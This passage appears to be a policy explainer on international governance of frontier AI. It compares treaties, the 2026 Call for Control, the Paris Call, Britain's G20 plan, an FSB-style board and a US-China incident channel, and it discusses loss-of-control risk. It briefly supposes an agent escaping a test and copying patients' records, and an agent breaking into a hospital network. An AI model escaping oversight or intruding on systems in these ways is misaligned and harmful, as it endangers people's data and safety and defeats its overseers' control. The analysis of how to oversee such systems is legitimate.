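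The pacts would be of little help in stopping the release of a dangerous Chinese model. Suppose Z.ai were about to release the trained parameters of a successor to GLM-5.2, and Western testers had reason to think the model would help novices make a biological weapon. The Pax Silica countries could try to deny the company more chips, but the model would already exist. To stop the release, they would have to persuade Z.ai or the Chinese government, and neither belongs to any of these pacts.

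## Where do the four governments stand on a treaty or a permanent international body?

The supply-chain pacts can't set limits for every frontier developer because China belongs to none of them. A treaty or a permanent international body might, but none of the four governments has endorsed a concrete proposal to create one. The United States rejects global governance of AI outright. Britain wants common standards that each country applies through its own laws, and hopes to reach agreement on them when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan thinks it is too early to settle on one approach, and India mainly wants a say in any rules others write.

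### The one binding text

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first legally binding AI treaty for signature in September 2024. Its full name is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The United States and Britain signed on the first day, and Japan followed in February 2025. India has not signed it.

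A government that ratifies the convention must ensure that its public authorities, and companies acting for them, use AI in ways that respect human rights and democracy. It must assess risks, give people a way to challenge harmful decisions, and consider banning uses incompatible with those rights. If a welfare office uses AI to reject benefit claims, for example, a claimant should be able to find out that AI was used and complain.

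For other companies, each government chooses whether to apply the convention's duties directly or take "other appropriate measures". The United States could therefore sign without promising to regulate OpenAI in any particular way.

The convention's exemptions cover most of what the AI institutes work on. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with people's rights. The convention might therefore apply if an agent escaped from a test and copied patients' records, but it doesn't require anybody to check whether an unreleased model could help with bioweapons.

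The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. As of mid-2025, too few had done so. Once in force, it will bind only the governments that have ratified it, and the United States, Britain and Japan do not appear to be among them.

### The Call for Control

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a proposal on frontier models but chose not to ask for a pause. In the previous two weeks, a former Anthropic researcher had warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

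The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies to adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation. It also asks UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

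"Mandatory" is an odd word in a request to companies, since a company can only bind itself. Governments could make testing mandatory in the ordinary sense by passing laws, but the signatories did not promise to do so.

The signatories set no thresholds and created no agency, and the text is not binding, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They also did not specify what governments would do if a model crossed a threshold. Suppose the institution set one at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. If a developer tested its next model and outside evaluators confirmed that it could do this, the institution would call governments together. They might ask the developer to wait, demand better safeguards, or only share information.

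Stubb himself would like a UN body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He left the form open because some governments have reservations about the UN, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). Støre thought the G7 and Britain's G20 presidency could offer more focused discussions.

The United States, Britain, Japan and India are all missing from the list of signatories on the Finnish president's website. The list remains open to new names, and half of the Network's ten members are on it: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. Press reports disagree about who signed. InfoCom counts 22 countries, but the list has 22 leaders, two of them Finnish and one the president of the European Commission, so they represent 20 countries and the EU. The Straits Times calls Singapore the only Asian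 country involved, but the list also includes Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

### The Paris Call

France tried again seven weeks later, on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together a different group of about 50 participants, some by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part. The French presidency's list of countries did not include India.

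The meeting ended with the Paris Call for the Security of Artificial Intelligence, described in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating and managing risks, drawing on the Network's work. Evaluators would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and on loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.

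Developers promised to be open about known risks, give qualified outside experts access, and have a way to switch their systems off. Governments promised to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. They will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, but they have not promised to create one.

This is more practical than September's text, because a standard format and a public repository would let an official in Delhi read what testers in London had found. But the signatories on the day were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* (2026). Britain did not sign, though it coordinates the Network whose work the framework would draw on.

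| | US | Britain | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Signed 2024 | Signed 2024 | Signed 2025 | Not signed |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Paris meeting, November 2026 | Treasury secretary took part | Prime minister took part | Prime minister took part | Not listed |
| Paris Call, at launch | No | No | No | No |

### The American refusal

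Michael Kratsios of the White House stated the American position in New Delhi in February: "We totally reject global governance of AI." The Straits Times' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* quotes both the remark and that day's US-India statement in favour of a global approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". In September President Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme".

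France's experience with the G7 suggests that the refusal in those statements extends beyond the UN and binding rules. At ministerial meetings in September and October, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, asked the G7 countries for a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. The group would have been small, with only the United States and its allies as members.

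Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the United States was not ready to join the other six in a statement and had asked to wait for the results of its own assessment. UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), which relays a Politico story, reports that an anonymous White House official called the plan vague and feared unnecessary bureaucracy. France published a chair's summary on 20 October instead of a joint statement and planned to raise the matter again in December.

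According to Le Hénanff, Britain and Japan were among the six, so their absence from the two calls doesn't mean they oppose every joint arrangement. The American answer was a request to wait, which is softer than Kratsios's statement. The administration also talks about safety with other governments when it chooses the format, as it has with China.

### Japan and India

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi agreed with much of the diagnosis in Paris. She said that two new security problems, the misuse of frontier AI in cyberattacks and loss of control, cross borders and need international cooperation, according to ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026).

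She did not accept the remedy. She said there were various approaches to making frontier AI safe, including how to supervise it, and that governments should discuss them further with both innovation and risk in mind. The next day Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara said Japan had stayed out of the Paris Call because the government was considering its response in light of international discussions and did not want to prejudge any approach.

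Takaichi offered the Hiroshima Process as a common basis for AI governance and said Japan would urge other countries to use it effectively. The process has no outside checks, so it can't meet either call unless the G7 changes it. Japan's position is at least consistent with its own law, which doesn't require developers to do any testing.

India is on neither list, but it has been open to a worldwide agreement. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi proposed a global compact on AI. It would be based on human oversight, safety by design and transparency, and would ban the use of AI in deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Britain offered a compact of its own a year later.

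Since then, Indian officials have mostly argued that Washington and Beijing should not make the rules without them. The Call for Control would have met part of this demand, since its signatories want every region to have access to evaluation and would work through the UN. India does not appear to have publicly explained why it hasn't signed.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Andy Burnham set out Britain's plan at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the day after the launch of the Call for Control. He argued in Burnham (2026), *PM speech at UNGA*, that Britain could be an "honest broker" because it is America's closest ally, has deep ties with the EU, and works with China, India and Brazil. He promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards". These would bring together initiatives he welcomed from others, including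 Norway's.

His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which governments agreed on principles "which everyone implemented at home in a way that was right for them". He mentioned neither a treaty nor an inspectorate. The next day, the foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that companies "cannot simply be left to their own devices" and that frontier models needed rigorous testing, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The speech did not propose a new institution.

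The tone was more urgent by 30 November, when Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI systems could build their successors with little or no human involvement. He cited a letter from AISI, whose staff believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* also quotes AISI's finding that there is no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

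The agreement that Burnham wants is called the Manchester Compact, after the city where G20 leaders will meet in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
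- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The middle two are close to what the Call for Control asks of companies and governments. The compact leaves out the institution.

Britain has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. Those standards will matter more than the guardrails, which almost any government could accept. A standard that specified how long developers must give outside testers with a model, and which safeguards must be removed for the tests, would give the G20 a specific requirement to accept or reject.

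The G20 is a sensible place to try because it includes all four governments and China, unlike the G7, the Network or Pax Silica. But expectations are low for the Miami summit, where the United States hands over the presidency. British officials will probably start with private talks, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico analysis. One senior figure described the approach as almost a "coalition of the willing", which presumably means going ahead with whichever countries agree. Burnham has conceded that the world can't wait until the Manchester summit to act.

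Other countries may not see Britain as an honest broker. The dispute over AISI's access to new models became public two days after his UN speech, and needing one side's permission to test the models under discussion is an obvious handicap for a broker. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who represents Britain in UN work on AI, warned in remarks reported by the Armenian outlet Mitk (2026) that France, Canada and the EU would push Britain out of the coordinating role if they could. Britain's advantage is that AISI has tested more unreleased models than any other foreign government body, so it can describe the problem from experience.

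### Canada's stability board

Canada has proposed a technology stability board modelled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which G20 leaders set up after the financial crisis, at their London summit in April 2009. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of all four governments and China. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations. It works roughly like this:

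1. Members look for weaknesses that could spread from one country to others.
2. They agree on a standard by consensus, often one that a specialist committee has drafted.
3. Each member puts the standard into its own rules.
4. Members review one another's progress, and the FSB publishes the results.

Every year, for example, the FSB names the banks whose failure could damage the world economy. It can't order JPMorgan Chase to do anything. But regulators have agreed that banks on the list should hold extra capital, and the Federal Reserve imposes that requirement on JPMorgan under American law.

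Even in finance, peer pressure does not always work. Regulators agreed on the last large package of post-crisis capital rules in 2017, but the United States had not adopted its version by 2025.

An AI board could copy most of this procedure. For example, members could agree on a test for dangerous cyber skills, run it on models from their own countries, and review one another's methods. The Network's guide for evaluators would be a reasonable first draft. Enforcing the standards would be harder. The FSB can manage without legal force of its own because its members' national regulators can revoke the licence of a bank that ignores them. The four governments' AI institutes have no such power over developers. Among the larger members, only the EU could apply a board's standards immediately. The United States, where most of the models come from, would have to pass a law or press companies informally,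 as it did in September.

### The UN and the US-China channel

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two permanent arrangements on AI, neither of which can inspect models or impose rules on governments. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested parties, with sessions planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

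The panel released its first thematic brief on the same day as the Call for Control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed both and encouraged experts from frontier developers and safety institutes to work with the panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026). The panel needs these experts because companies and a few institutes hold much of the best evidence about unreleased models. Its work overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, but a UN panel gives countries without an institute a more direct connection to the science.

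Separately, senior American and Chinese officials met on 20 September and pledged further talks on AI safety, and later that week Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for safety and incidents. Such a channel could be useful even without shared rules. If an AI agent running on Chinese servers broke into an American hospital, officials in Washington would want to know within hours whether China had ordered the attack or a company had lost control of its system, because a wrong guess could be dangerous.

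Little is public about how the channel works, including what counts as an incident and how soon each side must report one. There is no public record that either side had used it by early December. Britain, Japan and India are not part of the channel. They would benefit if it prevented a crisis, but they can't use it to ask about a model that worries them.

### Would a standing body work?

The case for a permanent body is that a frontier model's dangers cross borders, while one or two countries hold nearly all the power to examine such models. A body with agreed procedures would give other governments a way to get models examined that doesn't depend on lobbying, and it would outlast individual ministers.

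A treaty or permanent body would be hard to enforce because no body could compel the United States or China to comply. The IAEA is a limited precedent. Its inspectors track nuclear material, which is rare, physical and hard to make, whereas anyone can copy an AI model's trained parameters onto a few drives. The IAEA can report violations to the UN Security Council, but the United States and China both have a veto there.

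Supporters can reply that inspectors are useful even when they can't punish anyone, because governments behave differently when others can see what they do. Training a frontier model also takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are much easier to find than the finished model. A campaign in 2025 for international "red lines" on AI called for a list of prohibitions, "robust, auditable verification mechanisms" and an independent body to oversee them, as Gizmodo reported. The prohibitions should come first, because inspectors need to know what to look for. But the campaign left governments to decide what to prohibit, which is the hardest part for them.

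Secrecy is a related worry, because a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks is also a guide for attackers, developers want to protect their methods, and the American threshold for a dangerous cyber model is classified. The United States had doubts about showing an unreleased OpenAI model to the British, so it would be very unlikely to let a Chinese inspector examine one. The Paris Call deals with part of the problem by separating sensitive results from publishable ones. To deal with the rest, each country could test its own companies' models by a common method and report only whether a model had crossed a threshold. Other governments would have to trust the result, which is easier if they have watched the same testers run the same method on a model that anyone can download. The Network has practised something very like this.

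Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil-rights group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on undisturbed. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that politicians are losing control of the companies, not of the technology. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European AI law and existing laws against computer hacking, with prison sentences or fines in the billions.

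The Council of Europe's convention supports Spielkamp on the timing. Negotiations started in 2022, and three of the four governments have signed it but still appear not to have ratified it. The FSB is a partial counterexample, since G20 leaders set it up within months of the worst of the financial crisis, but they did so by enlarging a forum that had existed since 1999. A new AI body could be set up as fast only if it grew out of something like the Network. Enforcing existing law is quicker than agreeing a treaty or creating a new body, and governments can do it while pursuing those. However, it would not help India or Japan much, because the courts and regulators with the most power over the developers are American and European.

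The last objection is that a body with real authority over frontier AI would concentrate power. Whoever controlled it could decide which countries and companies may build the strongest models, and large developers might welcome testing rules that smaller rivals can't afford. India's complaint about the United States and China writing the rules together is a version of this objection.

But power over frontier AI is already concentrated, as the American ban in June showed. The Call for Control proposes an institution that would set standards, verify and convene, but could not license or ban. That makes it less of a threat to smaller countries, but also much less able to stop a release. A consensus rule like the FSB's would protect India from being outvoted, but it would also let the United States block any standard it disliked.
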